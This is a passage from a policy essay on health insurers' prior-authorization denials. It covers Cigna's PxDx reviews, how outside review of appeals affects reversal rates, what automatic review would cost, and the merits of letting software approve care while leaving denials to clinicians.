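Walter's physician works for the company that would have to pay for his rehabilitation, though this doesn't make the physician dishonest. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica didn't report that Cigna paid them to deny claims, but rewarding speed has much the same effect when accepting a denial is the quickest action.

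In one PxDx case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed the case and called the test "medically necessary and appropriate". The process took seven months. This is only one case, which reporters had reason to choose, but it shows why an internal appeal to another employee may not be enough.

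Some broader evidence suggests that outside review changes what employees do. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, whereas marketplace patients have to request outside review. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the automatic check makes Medicare Advantage plans take the first appeal more seriously, which would help explain why they reverse 67% of appealed denials and marketplace insurers only 43%. KFF's figures for a single company, Centene, fit this explanation, since it reversed more than 90% in Medicare Advantage and 54% on the marketplace. UnitedHealth's figures fit less well, because it reversed 81% in Medicaid, where outside review isn't automatic.

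Automatic outside review of denials upheld on appeal wouldn't cost much. Marketplace insurers upheld about 166,000 denials on appeal in 2024, and patients took at least 5,881 of them to an outside reviewer. If all of them had gone to outside review at $500 each, a price assumed here for illustration, the total would have been $83 million, or about $1 for each of the 85 million claims those insurers denied. Automatic review would still cover only patients who had already appealed once. A state could go further and require outside review of some denials before they take effect, starting with care that can't wait.

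Outside reviewers aren't necessarily impartial. In WISeR, which the government is testing in Medicare, the reviewers are outside companies whose pay depends on refusals. The federal external-review process for private plans forbids this kind of incentive. A plan may not reward review organizations for upholding denials, and it must rotate cases among at least three of them.

### Letting software approve but not deny

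Many of the state laws let software approve care but leave denials to clinicians. This rule suits health insurance better than lending because insurers approve most requests. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans approved nearly 49 million of 53 million requests in full. If software had handled all those approvals and physicians had spent 20 minutes on each of the 4.1 million denials, the reviews would have taken about 1.4 million hours. At $150 an hour, they would have cost $205 million, or about $6 for each of the 33 million members. Physicians would also have to read some requests they ended up approving, but even if that doubled the cost per member, it would be small compared with the price of Walter's two weeks.

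The rule does leave the software's wrongful approvals unchecked. These raise other members' premiums, and unnecessary procedures can injure people. But having physicians check every approval isn't obviously better. Suppose software approves 8,000 requests, of which 3% are unjustified and cost $2,000 each. Physicians who caught 40% of these mistakes would save $192,000, but at 10 minutes a file their reviews would cost $200,000. If they also refused 1% of the justified requests, 78 patients would lose care they should have had. Checking a random sample of 400 approvals would cost $10,000 and show whether the error rate was rising.

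Doctors and hospitals have AI too. A hospital's software can learn which phrases win approval and put them in every request. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) warns that AI on both sides could increase the back-and-forth over prior authorization without reducing costs. Insurers would then have reason to make their software stricter and send more requests to physician reviewers, who would have less time for each.

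The one-sided rule also has an older weakness. By Cigna's own description, PxDx already did what the rule requires, paying matching claims automatically and sending the rest to a doctor. A regulator could send a random sample of those denials to the kind of outside panel that can check overrides, and fine the insurer if too many are wrong.
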